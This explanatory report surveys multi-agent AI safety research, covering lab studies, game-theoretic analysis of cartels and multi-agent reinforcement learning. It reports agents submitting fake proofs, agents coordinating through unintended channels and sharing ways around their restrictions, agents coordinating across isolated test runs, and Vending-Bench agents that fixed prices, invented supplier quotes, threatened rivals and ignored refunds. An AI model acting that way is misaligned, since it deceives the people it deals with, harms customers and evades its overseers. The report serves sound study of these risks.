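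Only 14% of the agents cheated. Some had hesitated until they saw others' fake proofs accepted, and concluded that the warning was a bluff. Honest agents also kept losing problems they were working on, because a problem left the pool as soon as any agent submitted an accepted answer. Another 24% refused to cheat and objected by alerting other agents, filing bug reports or suggesting repairs. One went on strike. The remaining 62% never noticed. The objectors failed because nobody read the complaints channel during the run, and agents had no way to remove a fake proof or penalise its author. The DeepMind researchers recommended giving agents ways to settle disputes, along with penalties that rise with repeated offences.

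This is valuable safety research, and a company that wants to sell automated research would also need it, since a customer who pays for 71 proofs doesn't want 34 fakes. Some of the experiments in Anthropic's 2026 study also serve both purposes. In one, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as which candidate to hire. The facts all four shared favoured the worse option, while each agent's private facts favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups running the Mythos 5 model chose correctly in about 85% of cases, and groups running other Claude models in 17% to 36%. In another experiment, 45 agents with a shared forum searched open-source software for security flaws and found 266. A set of independent agents found 21, but used about a quarter as many tokens and had a smaller area to search. Anthropic judged the two methods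 roughly equal in cost per flaw within that area.

Other parts of the study fit the incentive argument less well. Companies that sell AI agents have little reason to fund research showing that their agents will form a cartel, but Anthropic tested whether its agents would, found that they did, and published the result. It also studied how its agents behave when they receive conflicting orders, after noticing similar behaviour in real use.

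All the agents in the study were Claude models, though, and copies of one model tend to make similar choices. When 30 agents started building a game at once, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. In a repeated game where players could cooperate or betray one another, the agents all chose the same strategy and betrayed one another at the same time. Anthropic expects more varied behaviour outside the laboratory, where agents will have different histories and come from different developers. Its price-fixing result may therefore exaggerate how easily rival companies' agents would collude, and may offer little evidence about potential misunderstandings between them.

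Routine tests of new models cover even less. Developers report how they tested a model in a document called a system card. According to Anderson, the only multi-agent evaluations in system cards by late August 2026 were Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated business contest, and some basic ability tests of Anthropic's Opus 5. An outside company, Andon Labs, built Vending-Bench Arena and has run it with models from different developers.

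| Work | Whose agents | Who ran the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Tomašev and colleagues | Many developers' | No experiments |
| Google DeepMind's mathematics study | Google DeepMind's own | Google DeepMind |
| Anthropic's 2026 study | Anthropic's own | Anthropic |
| Vending-Bench Arena | Several developers' | Andon Labs |

Labs ran the experiments themselves in only two of these four, the same two that concern one company's own agents. Researchers outside the labs ran the experiments with rivals' models. This fits the incentive argument fairly well, although labs now do much more multi-agent safety research than the 2024 count suggested, and some of it has no obvious commercial benefit. Labs have also funded outside research, though neither Srinivasan's group nor Paliskara's put different models in the same team.

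A lab can imitate several principals using only its own models, as Anthropic did by giving each seller its own profits to maximise. This is enough for studying conflicts of interest, but not for finding out what happens when agents that one lab trained to be trusting deal with agents that another lab trained to bargain hard.

### Incidents the labs could not ignore

In 2026 agents began coordinating in ways their developers had not approved. The best-known case is the break-in at Hugging Face, during which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through channels OpenAI had not intended for messaging. Some reasoned that they should carry on because other agents were already taking part. Clark reports that a few weeks earlier, agents identifying themselves as OpenAI's had left about 18,000 posts on an obscure German wiki. They were only supposed to read the web, but they used the wiki to share answers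 and ways around their restrictions. The UK's AI Security Institute also found that instances of Anthropic's Mythos 5 had coordinated across test runs that should have been separate.

These cases don't show how often ordinary customers' agents would do the same. Anderson notes that OpenAI had switched off its monitoring for the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, and had used models that refused fewer requests for cyberattacks.

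The industry reacted quickly. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had slowed its frontier development while it strengthened its safeguards. More than 100 companies, including Anthropic and Google, signed an open letter warning of AI-powered cyberattacks. This fits Delaney and colleagues' account of how reputation should work, because in each incident the agents came from one company and everyone knew which. A loss caused jointly by two labs' agents would be a harder test of that account, because each lab could blame the other.

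The incidents also support Critch's warning about multi-agent training. Labs train agents to work as subagents, which take tasks from a coordinating agent, because customers want large jobs done. According to Anderson, OpenAI believes this training played an important part in making its agents defer to one another. If so, the same training made the agents more useful in teams and made it easier for them to join in an attack. Anderson expects labs to do more of this training, and make it more complex, as they prepare agents for bigger tasks. Counting research on cooperation between agents as safety research would therefore give labs credit for some work that adds to the risk.

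### Vending machines and cartels

Vending-Bench Arena may show a conflict between protecting an agent's own user and treating everyone else well. Each agent runs a simulated vending machine, buying stock from suppliers and selling it to customers. The machines share a location, so the agents can undercut one another or collude. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices. Its successor, Opus 4.7, invented quotes from other suppliers when negotiating and ignored hundreds of customers' requests for refunds.

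Anderson reports that Anthropic traced this behaviour, which included threats against rivals, to training in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Training agents to resist makes sense, because an agent that believes whatever a supplier writes will lose its user's money. But an agent trained to expect exploitation might also come to treat every supplier and competitor as an opponent.

Anthropic left this training out of the next model, Opus 4.8. Anderson says the bad behaviour disappeared, while Andon Labs says it largely disappeared. The model also made less money, and hostile agents could exploit it more easily. In effect, Anthropic accepted worse results for the machine's owner in exchange for better treatment of everyone else, which a simple version of the incentive argument would not predict.

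*Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* reports that the model turned down one price-fixing arrangement because the plan was risky and probably against the rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had declined such offers on the grounds that honesty mattered more than short-term profit. An agent that behaves well for fear of being caught may behave differently when it sees no risk of punishment.

The old behaviour reappeared in later models. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to propose price-fixing when it competed with Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Fable 5 also planned to make a competitor depend on it for supplies so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other business simulations, it formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reported that Opus 5 set a record for the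 test while inventing suppliers' bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. Either Anthropic had brought back something like the omitted training, or other training can produce the same behaviour.

Opus 4.8's behavior suggests that protecting one's own user can make the group worse off, but it doesn't isolate the cause. Anthropic removed the business training and the training against hostile agents together, and the business training alone might have taught the model to lie and form cartels. Successive models also differ in many other ways. GPT-5.5 made more money than Opus 4.7 in the arena while quoting real prices and refunding every customer, so an agent can serve its owner well without cheating customers or suppliers. But GPT-5.5 did join price cartels, so honesty towards the people an agent deals with and willingness to compete may be separate habits that need separate training.

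Because Andon Labs can see every message in the arena, it has already been able to name the model that proposed a cartel, which may not be possible in ordinary markets. Journalists can then repeat the name. Mixed tests run by outsiders can thus restore some of the reputational incentive that Delaney and colleagues found missing.

To find the cause, Anthropic could train four versions of one model: one with both kinds of training, one with neither, and one with each kind alone. It could then enter each version in the arena many times against the same rivals and dishonest suppliers. Only a developer can run this experiment on a frontier model. The arena usually scores agents by their bank balance, which a successful cartel raises, so researchers would also have to add up what customers and honest suppliers lost. If training against hostile agents saved the owner $300 but cost customers and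 honest suppliers $500, the group as a whole would be $200 worse off.

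## What game theorists and economists contribute

When agents fix prices, as they did in Vending-Bench Arena, a machine learning engineer might change the agents' instructions or training. An economist would ask why no seller undercuts the others, and what change to the market would make undercutting worthwhile. When the agents act for different principals, changing the market may be the only option, because no one can instruct all the agents, while a platform or a government can change the rules they all trade under.

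A machine learning degree covers little of what game theorists and economists know. Game theorists model what each participant can do and stands to gain. They look for equilibria, which are combinations of strategies in which no participant can do better by changing only their own. Economists also design rules that reward good behaviour, and use market data to work out whether one thing caused another.

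### When a cartel holds

Suppose two agents sell the same product for different firms, and each sets a high or a low price every week. If both choose the high price, each earns $3,000 that week. If both choose the low one, each earns $1,000. If only one undercuts, it earns $5,000 and the other earns nothing.

In a single week, each agent earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does. It earns 5 instead of 3 against a high-priced rival, and 1 instead of 0 against a low-priced one. So both charge the low price and earn 1, although they could have earned 3 by both charging the high price. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and here customers benefit from the low prices.

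If the agents meet every week, they can punish each other. Suppose each follows a strategy called grim trigger: charge the high price until the other agent undercuts, then charge the low price for ever. Let the discount factor δ be what a dollar next week is worth today, so that a seller with δ = 0.9 values it at 90 cents. Keeping the price high is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

Undercutting earns 5 once and 1 in every later week:

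5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

The cartel holds if keeping the price high is worth at least as much as undercutting. Multiplying both values by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

The threat of a price war is credible because, once the war starts, an agent that returned to the high price alone would earn 0 instead of 1. The agents can also sustain the cartel without exchanging messages, which makes it hard to prosecute under laws aimed at explicit agreements.

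Suppose both sellers have a discount factor of 0.6, just enough to sustain the cartel. Any one of the following changes would break it.

| Change to the market | Effect on the sellers | Discount factor the cartel needs |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.50 |
| A third seller enters | Each earns 2 at high prices and 0.67 at low ones; an undercutter still earns 5 | 0.69 |
| Rivals notice a price cut one week late | An undercutter earns 5 for two weeks | 0.71 |
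| Undercutting would also win a large contract | An undercutter earns 9 | 0.75 |
| The market has a one-in-four chance of closing each week | Future profits count for a quarter less | 0.67 |
| Sellers who keep prices high risk a fine, costing 1 a week on average | Each earns 2 at high prices | 0.75 |
| A subsidy raises profits at low prices | Each earns 2 at low prices | 0.67 |

The subsidy works by making the price war less painful, so the threat of one deters less. If competition left sellers with nothing, the cartel would need a discount factor of only 0.4. A website that publishes every price immediately helps customers compare sellers, but it also helps a cartel catch cheats by removing the delay in noticing price cuts.

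The formula shows when a cartel can survive, not whether one will form. Even very patient sellers are in equilibrium if both always charge the low price. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that the theory of repeated games identifies the outcomes sellers could sustain, but not which one a particular pair will reach. Economists run experiments to find that out.

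### Cartels among simple learning programs

The best-known experiment, in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020), used programs far simpler than language models. The programs set sellers' prices by Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. Each program kept a table that estimated the long-run profit from every price in every situation. It usually picked the price with the highest estimate, occasionally tried one at random, and updated the table with the result. A situation was the pair of prices charged in the last period, so with two sellers and 15 possible prices there were 225 situations and 3,375 entries in each table. The programs started with no information about the market and could not communicate.

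On a scale where 0% is the profit under competition and 100% is the profit of a monopolist, two sellers averaged 85%, three sellers averaged 64%, and four averaged 56%. Less patient sellers earned less. Lowering the discount factor from 0.95, the value in the main experiments, to 0.35 reduced the figure for two sellers to 16%. In this market, grim trigger needs a discount factor of about 0.4 to sustain collusion. Profits fell gradually, starting when the discount factor was still well above that level, so the theory predicted the direction of the change better than its shape.

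Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to undercut the other for a single period. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the cut lost money for the program that made it. This looks like punishment, though milder than grim trigger, which never appeared. Programs that experiment with prices would sooner or later undercut by accident, and under grim trigger they would be stuck in a price war.

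Critics doubted that this posed much of a threat to real firms. With mid-range settings, the programs took an average of 850,000 periods to settle, or about 19 months for sellers who change their prices every minute. Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, in *Artificial Collusion*, add that the firms must commit to the same algorithm with the same settings and start it at the same moment, which would itself suggest a cartel agreement. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) found no evidence that Q-learning is widely used to set prices.

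In a later paper, *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) question whether the price wars are punishment for cheating. They trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning programs, switched off the learning and tested what each pair had learned. As in earlier work, the programs kept prices high, and forcing one to cut its price set off a price war. But forcing a program to raise its price set off the same kind of price war in 960 pairs. In 914 pairs, prices returned to the same place from every possible starting point, so their return after a cut is not evidence of a rule against cheating. The programs kept prices high because they had never discovered how to cheat well, though the researchers calculated that the best way to cheat each partner would have raised profits by 17.5% on average.

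*Learning to Charge More* (2025) supports this explanation with a proof that prices can get stuck above the competitive level once Q-learning programs stop experimenting, because the programs never learn how profitable undercutting would be. Economists call this spurious collusion, as opposed to genuine collusion, which is sustained by the threat of punishment.

Customers pay the same either way, but the remedies may differ. The changes in the table above work by making it profitable to cheat, so they may have little effect on programs that already miss a profitable way to cheat. Giving those programs a new opponent may have a large effect. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso matched programs from separate training runs, the increase in price above the competitive level shrank by 80%. Calvano's group had found a similar drop after swapping partners, although the increase partly returned when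 the programs could keep learning. A platform that reshuffled sellers once might therefore lower prices only temporarily.

### Language models as sellers

The objection about speed does not apply to language models. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two agents running GPT-4, now a very old model, in a market like Calvano's for only 300 periods. Each agent saw the last 100 periods of prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The researchers told each agent to maximise long-run profit, but did not mention collusion, describe the demand for the product or say that the competitor was a computer.

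The researchers tried two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. In one they told the agent not to do anything that undermined profitability, and in the other they told it that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Prices ended above the competitive level with both, but the profitability version led to much higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. When they repeated that version with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under monopoly.

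The agents' notes sometimes warned against price wars. To test whether such notes affected prices, Fish and colleagues rewound the experiment to an earlier period, replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, and let it choose again. Its price rose by about 5% of a monopolist's markup, while a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by about as much. Economists can ask human managers why they chose a price, but they cannot run this kind of experiment on them.

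The researchers needed only to query the model for all of this, because the notes are part of the text they send to it. Academic access programmes at OpenAI and Google supported the work, as did Anthropic. The Q-learning experiments did not involve a lab's model.

In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 to test which differences between sellers break a cartel. They made an agent patient or short-sighted by changing the period over which it was supposed to maximise profit.

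| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's past prices | 7% |
| One language model and one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

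The results for patience and information fit the theory. An agent can't punish a price cut it can't see, and the threat of punishment does little to deter an agent that puts little weight on the future. Three sellers took longer to settle on a high price but still did so, which suggests that adding a single competitor may not restore competition. Models of different sizes also colluded about as well as identical ones, with the larger model leading and the smaller one following.

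How a firm sets up its pricing agent can matter as much as which model it uses. Bichler and colleagues found that agents kept prices high when they chose a price every period after seeing the full record of both sellers' prices. Agents that revised a pricing plan every 25 periods, using a summary of past results, moved towards competitive prices when they faced one another. An inspector who checked only a firm's model and instructions could therefore miss a setup that keeps prices high.

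### Evidence from petrol stations

Experiments show what agents can do in an invented market. It is harder to find out what pricing software does in a real market, because firms choose when to adopt it. If firms earn more after adopting the software, the software may be the cause, or the owners may have bought it because they expected a good year.

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, faced this problem with German petrol stations, and didn't know which stations had adopted the software. They inferred adoption from sudden changes in how each station set its prices, most of which occurred around the time the software became widely available. To separate cause from coincidence, they used adoption decisions made at each brand's headquarters. A head office that buys software for a whole chain is unlikely to be responding to conditions on one particular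 street, so if stations' margins rise when their head office adopts, the software is the more plausible cause.

According to the group's 2020 working paper, adopting the software raised margins by 9% on average, but not at stations without a local competitor. In markets with two stations, margins rose 28% where both had adopted it and didn't change where only one had. If the software simply helped a station understand its customers, it should also have helped lone adopters and stations with no competitor. The gains appeared where programs could respond to each other, which suggests that the programs weakened competition. A similar study of language-model agents would need price records and a way to tell when firms began using agents.

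### Designing the rules

Mechanism design works backwards from a desired outcome to the rules, but participants know things the designer doesn't, and may lie about them.

In experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, teams that shared a computing budget did better when a lead agent ranked their jobs by value. If the agents serve different users, each has a reason to exaggerate the value of its own job. Suppose three agents want the same machine tonight, for jobs worth $10, $7 and $4. A designer could auction the machine to the highest bidder, who would pay the second-highest bid.

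If all three bid honestly, the agent with the $10 job wins, pays $7 and comes out $3 ahead. It would still pay $7 if it bid more, and it would lose the machine if it bid less than $7. The agent with the $7 job could win by bidding $11, but it would then pay $10 for something worth $7 to it. No agent acting alone can gain by lying, whatever the others bid, so the machine goes to the most valuable job even though the designer doesn't know which job that is.

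The guarantee covers agents that act alone. If the other two agreed to bid nothing in return for a share of the savings, the winner would pay nothing, and the machine's owner would lose $7. Language models may not need an explicit agreement to keep bids low. Fish and colleagues also ran auctions in which two agents valued an item equally and the winner paid its own bid. Competition should push both bids up to the item's full value. But agents told that lower bids mean lower payments each made an average profit of 11.5% of the item's value, compared with 0.6% for agents told that higher bids win more often. A designer can prove that a rule resists lies by any one agent, but someone still has to test whether real agents collude under it.

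Payment can also be the wrong way to decide who gets something. Few people would want a clinic's last appointment to go to the patient whose agent has the most money. Designers can instead give every patient an equal budget of points, but patients would then need a reason to save points for when they are most ill.

### 1,535 dilemmas for language models

A research group led by Zhijing Jin has tested frontier models on a much wider range of games. Jin reported in *Multi-Agent Generative AI*, a summary of a talk, that models chose the socially beneficial action in 62% of cases. The current version of the study, *GT-HarmBench* by Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026), reports 61%.

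The researchers started with 1,612 risks from a public database and used GPT-5.1 to pick out the 604 that involved strategic interaction. GPT-5.1 then turned these into scenarios based on six standard games and discarded those that seemed unrealistic or didn't match their game. In one scenario, the defence ministers of two rival states each decide whether to limit autonomous weapons or speed up their deployment. Two copies of the same model played the two sides, each making one choice without communicating. The researchers counted how often the pair reached the outcome with the highest total payoff.

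| Game | The players' problem | Scenarios | Best joint outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each gains by exploiting the other | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each wants the other to give way, and disaster follows if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation pays best, but only if both cooperate | 317 | 57% |
| Coordination | Both need to make the same choice | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to make the same choice, but they prefer different ones | 141 | 47% |
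| No conflict | The same outcome is best for both | 28 | 100% |

The 15 models came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek, and newer models have since replaced most of them. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest, at 87%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 63%, Gemini 3 Pro at 46%, Grok 4.1 Fast at 35% and Qwen3 30B at 33%. The gap was widest in the prisoner's dilemma, where Opus 4.5 reached the best joint outcome in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. Pairs of different models scored 6 points lower on average than pairs of copies of the same model, and the most cooperative models took most of the loss.

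The overall figure combines different kinds of failure. A model that exploits its opponent in the prisoner's dilemma may be doing what its principal wants. In the battle of the sexes, two models that make different choices help nobody. On average, the models made the same choice 47% of the time, slightly less than the 50% that two players would get by tossing coins.

The score also counts only the two players' payoffs. In the game between two sellers described above, keeping prices high would count as the best outcome, because the sellers would earn 6 in total instead of 5 or 2. Training models to score well on such tests might make them better at forming cartels as well as at avoiding arms races. Tests of cooperation need to count harm to outsiders before anyone treats a high score as a sign of safety.

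Cobben and colleagues also tested five mechanisms on six of the models by describing each one in the scenario. A trusted mediator who privately recommended an action to each side raised the share of best joint outcomes by 31 percentage points, while binding contracts raised it by only 3. Contracts made outcomes worse in chicken, because models that read that the other side would give way often refused to give way themselves. Both sides held firm in 38% of scenarios with contracts, compared with 6% without. A real contract would have forced at least one side to give way, so the experiment tests how models respond to a description of a contract more than how well contracts work.

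### Where equilibrium theory falls short

Language models can change their behaviour when only the description of a game changes, whereas game theory usually assumes that players know what they want and pursue it consistently. Adding numerical payoffs to Cobben's scenarios made models choose the best joint outcome 10.6 percentage points less often in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken. When models saw only the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma, with no story, they made the selfish choice 91% of the time. Even shuffling the order of the options cut success in the coordination game by 10.5 points.

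An agent's patience is just as hard to measure. Fish and colleagues told GPT-4 agents that profit received sooner was always better than profit received later. In theory, this should weaken a cartel, and experiments with people support this. But the average price was 1.685 with the instruction and 1.689 without it, and the agents' plans mentioned price wars more often with it. Possibly, any mention of the future made the agents think about it more. Keppo's instructions about how far ahead to look did change prices, although on a different model. An economist therefore can't read an agent's discount factor from its instructions and put it in the formula.

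Economists have faced this problem before, because people don't behave like the players in textbooks either. Behavioural game theory uses equilibrium as a benchmark and measures how actual behaviour departs from it. Keppo and colleagues took this approach. They first checked that their agents could come within 5% of the best price for a monopolist and of the competitive price in a one-off game. The researchers then used the theory to predict which way prices would move, without assuming that the agents had calculated an equilibrium.

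This helps less when a game has several equilibria and nobody knows which one to use as the benchmark. One response is to study how agents reach an equilibrium as they learn, which is mostly the work of multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers. Another is to ask whether AI agents have options that people lack. *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, invites economists to work on agents that can show each other some of their code or reasoning. Much of the rest of the agenda is about using economics to align a single model.

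The cartel example changes if the sellers can read each other's code. Suppose both run the same program, which charges the high price if the other seller's program is identical and the low price otherwise. Each then earns 3. A seller that switches to any other program faces a low price and earns at most 1. The cartel holds even if the sellers meet only once, so making them less patient would not break it. A regulator who allowed agents to inspect one another's code, perhaps to build trust, might make collusion much easier.

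Robust mechanism design is the study of rules that work even when the designer doesn't know what the participants are able to do. The institute highlights a result that Carroll published in 2015 about contracts that pay an agent a fixed share of what it produces. Suppose the share is 30%, and the principal knows of one way to do the job, which produces $100 and costs the agent $10 in effort. The agent would earn $30, for a net gain of $20. It may have other methods that the principal doesn't know about, but it will use one only if its net gain is at least $20. Its share must then be at least $20, so it must produce at least $66.67, of which the principal keeps at least $46.67. For an AI agent, the share could be a reward during training instead of money.

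The guarantee fails if the agent can cause a large loss that it doesn't have to pay for. Suppose a gamble costs the agent nothing and is equally likely to make $200 or lose $1,000. The agent expects to earn $30, half of its $60 share of a win, so it prefers the gamble to the ordinary job. The principal loses $430 on average. Carroll's result assumes the agent can't take such actions, and the institute argues that nobody should make that assumption about AI agents. It asks economists to find the best contract when lowering the chance of serious harm also makes the agent less useful.

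## What multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers contribute

Game theory often doesn't determine whether two agents will end up cooperating or betraying each other, so multi-agent reinforcement learning researchers study how agents learn to do one or the other. A learning agent adjusts its parameters (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to earn more reward. Most methods assume that the agent's surroundings follow fixed rules. But when several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' surroundings, so those surroundings change with every update. Researchers call this non-stationarity.

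*Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, 2018) shows that learning can fail even in a tiny game when both agents learn at once. One agent controls a number x and tries to lower the product xy, while the other controls y and tries to raise it. The only equilibrium is x = y = 0. Each agent repeatedly moves its number a small step in the direction that helps it. Every step would be an improvement if the other number stayed fixed, but because both move, they circle the equilibrium and drift outwards. With a step size of 0.1, they are 64% further from the equilibrium after 100 steps than at the start.

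### Two learners in a dilemma

*Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) uses a prisoner's dilemma in which each agent gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 0 and the other gets −3. An agent that cooperates instead of defecting therefore lowers its own payoff by 1 and raises the other agent's by 2.

Suppose the agents play this game many times. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q. Agent 1 reciprocates: if agent 2 cooperated in the last round, agent 1 cooperates with probability r, and otherwise it defects. Agent 1 therefore cooperates in a share rq of the rounds, and the average payoffs are

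V₁ = −2 + 2q − rq

V₂ = −2 + 2rq − q.

Agent 2 gains by cooperating more whenever r, agent 1's level of reciprocation, is above 0.5. Agent 1 always does better in the short run by reciprocating less. Suppose r starts at 0.6 and agent 2's level of cooperation, q, starts at 0.5, and both agents learn with a step size of 0.25. In the first update, agent 2 raises q to 0.55, but agent 1 cuts r to 0.475, so agent 2 no longer gains by cooperating. After six updates, neither agent cooperates at all. Their average payoffs have fallen from −1.3 and −1.9 to −2 each, although each agent's updates would have improved its own payoff if the other agent had not changed.

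### Opponent shaping, step by step

Opponent shaping tries to prevent this by having an agent take account of how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. The best-known method, LOLA, comes from Foerster's paper. Write θ₁ and θ₂ for the two agents' parameters, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ for the slope of a quantity as θ₁ or θ₂ changes. An ordinary learner improves V₁(θ₁, θ₂), its return against the other agent as it is now. A LOLA agent works differently:

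1. It predicts agent 2's next update. LOLA assumes that agent 2 is an ordinary learner, so θ₂ will move by η∇₂V₂, where η is agent 2's step size.
2. It considers its own return after that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂).
3. It works out how changing θ₁ would change this future return. This adds a term to the ordinary slope ∇₁V₁, namely η × ∇₂V₁ × ∇₁∇₂V₂.
4. It changes θ₁ in the direction that the combined slope indicates.

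In the extra term, ∇₂V₁ is what agent 1 gains when agent 2 changes its behaviour, and ∇₁∇₂V₂ is how much agent 1 can influence the direction of that change. In the example, θ₁ is r and θ₂ is q. The ordinary slope for agent 1 is −q = −0.5, so without the extra term it would reciprocate less. The extra term is 0.25 × (2 − 0.6) × 2 = 0.7, which brings the sum to +0.2, so agent 1 instead raises r from 0.6 to 0.65. (LOLA drops another term, which would reduce the sum to 0.15.) If agent 1 could not respond to agent 2's past moves, ∇₁∇₂V₂ would be zero and shaping would have no effect.

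Foerster and colleagues trained 50 pairs of agents with each method. Ordinary learners averaged −1.98 a round. LOLA agents averaged −1.06, close to the score for full cooperation, and mostly played tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the other agent's last move. An agent scored higher by switching to LOLA, whichever of the two methods its partner used. A more elaborate version of LOLA that anticipated a LOLA partner's attempts to shape its learning gained nothing by doing so.

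The group also tried a game in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a grid. An agent earns a point for any coin it takes, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points. Ordinary learners took whatever coins they could reach, while about 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour.

A shaper cooperates because doing so raises its own reward, and sometimes exploiting the other agent raises it more. In the example, suppose agent 1 settles on r = 0.51 and agent 2 learns to cooperate every time. Agent 1 then averages −0.51, which is better than it would get from full cooperation. Agent 2 averages −1.98, barely better than if nobody cooperated, and game theorists call this kind of outcome extortion.

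### Where opponent shaping breaks

LOLA requires access to the other agent's parameters, which a rival company is unlikely to share. When Foerster's agents had to infer those parameters from behaviour, the share of the coins they collected that were their own colour fell to about 60%.

LOLA also assumes that the other agent isn't shaping, and as *COLA* (2022) points out, this is false when two LOLA agents meet. Letcher and colleagues describe a game in which two people ride a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways. Each finds it easier to pedal forwards, but they get nowhere if both do. Each LOLA agent pedals harder because it expects the other to give way. With a step size of 0.1 and equal effort, each ends up with a loss of 0.44, whereas ordinary learners would have a loss of 0. Letcher's group fixed this with a method that reduces shaping when it conflicts with stable learning. The method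 still learned tit-for-tat in the prisoner's dilemma.

In *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Zhao, Grosse and colleagues (2022) found that LOLA may update two neural networks in very different ways when they behave identically but have different parameters. With neural networks, LOLA often ended in constant defection, even in the simple game where it had first succeeded. Their version of LOLA measures changes in behaviour instead of changes in parameters, and it learned to reciprocate more reliably.

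The computation LOLA requires grows with the square of the number of parameters. For a model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, that square is about 5 × 10¹⁹.

A Google team avoided most of these explicit calculations about a partner's learning. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to play the prisoner's dilemma in games of 100 rounds. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against a randomly chosen fixed strategy, without being told which it was facing. The agents learned to work this out and adapt during the game. Adapting made them open to extortion, so each learned to extort the other, and their attempts pushed both towards cooperation. Agents that knew their opponent's identity from the start ended up defecting, as did agents that trained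 only with another learner. This suggests that the variety of partners mattered more than explicit calculation about their learning, though the team tested only one game.

### Testing agents with strangers

Agents that train together may do well only because they have adapted to one another. Melting Pot, a set of test games from DeepMind, therefore tests them with agents they haven't trained with. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) compares the problem to that of a company building self-driving cars, which can't know whether its cars will be a small minority on the road or most of the traffic. In "visitor" tests, a few of the trained agents join a larger group of unfamiliar ones, while in "resident" tests the trained agents are the majority. Another type of test uses copies of one agent for every player,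 to see what would happen if everyone behaved as that agent does.

In one game, players earn rewards by picking berries, but the berries stop growing unless somebody leaves the orchard to clean a polluted river. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes an expanded set of more than 50 such environments and more than 250 tests.

The main score is the average reward of the trained agents, not the strangers, so agents that gained reward at the strangers' expense could score well. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also recording what happens to the strangers' rewards, as a sign of how the agents might affect people. This second measure is probably more useful for safety research.

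Melting Pot's agents move around simple simulated worlds and don't talk. Concordia replaces those worlds with written scenes. Language models write their characters' actions, and another model, acting as game master, determines what happens. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 contest in which 25 teams submitted agents for five kinds of scene: haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends, organising a strike, allying two villages against raiders, and playing games on a reality show. The teams did not know the exact scenes or the other characters in advance.

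On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score was 0.43, and only five agents clearly beat a standard baseline. Scenes that called for persuasion, negotiation or discouraging antisocial behaviour each lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. These results are weak evidence about current models, because every team had to use Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, which is now very old. Several teams also reported much better scores on the practice scenes, so they may have fitted their agents too closely to those. The test's designers also have to decide whose interests count, since Concordia treats a successful strike as cooperation, although it looks a lot like collusion from the employer's side.

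### Do language models pick this up by themselves?

More than 100 contributors from 13 countries helped draw up a list of AI safety research priorities after a meeting in Singapore in May 2026. They credited multi-agent reinforcement learning with progress against miscoordination, conflict and collusion, but judged that nobody had yet transferred its techniques to frontier systems.

This would matter less if language models learned to deal with other agents as a by-product of becoming more capable. *Single-Agent Scaling Fails Multi-Agent Intelligence* (Hu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 41 open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families, released between 2023 and 2025. Four tests covered mathematics, coding and academic knowledge. Two others had questions about what people in a story believe or feel, and one had questions about how to coordinate in four cooperative games.

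| Qwen models compared | Mathematics, coding and knowledge | Understanding others |
|---|---|---|
| About 8 billion parameters, first to third generation | 0.23 to 0.64 | 0.44 to 0.55 |
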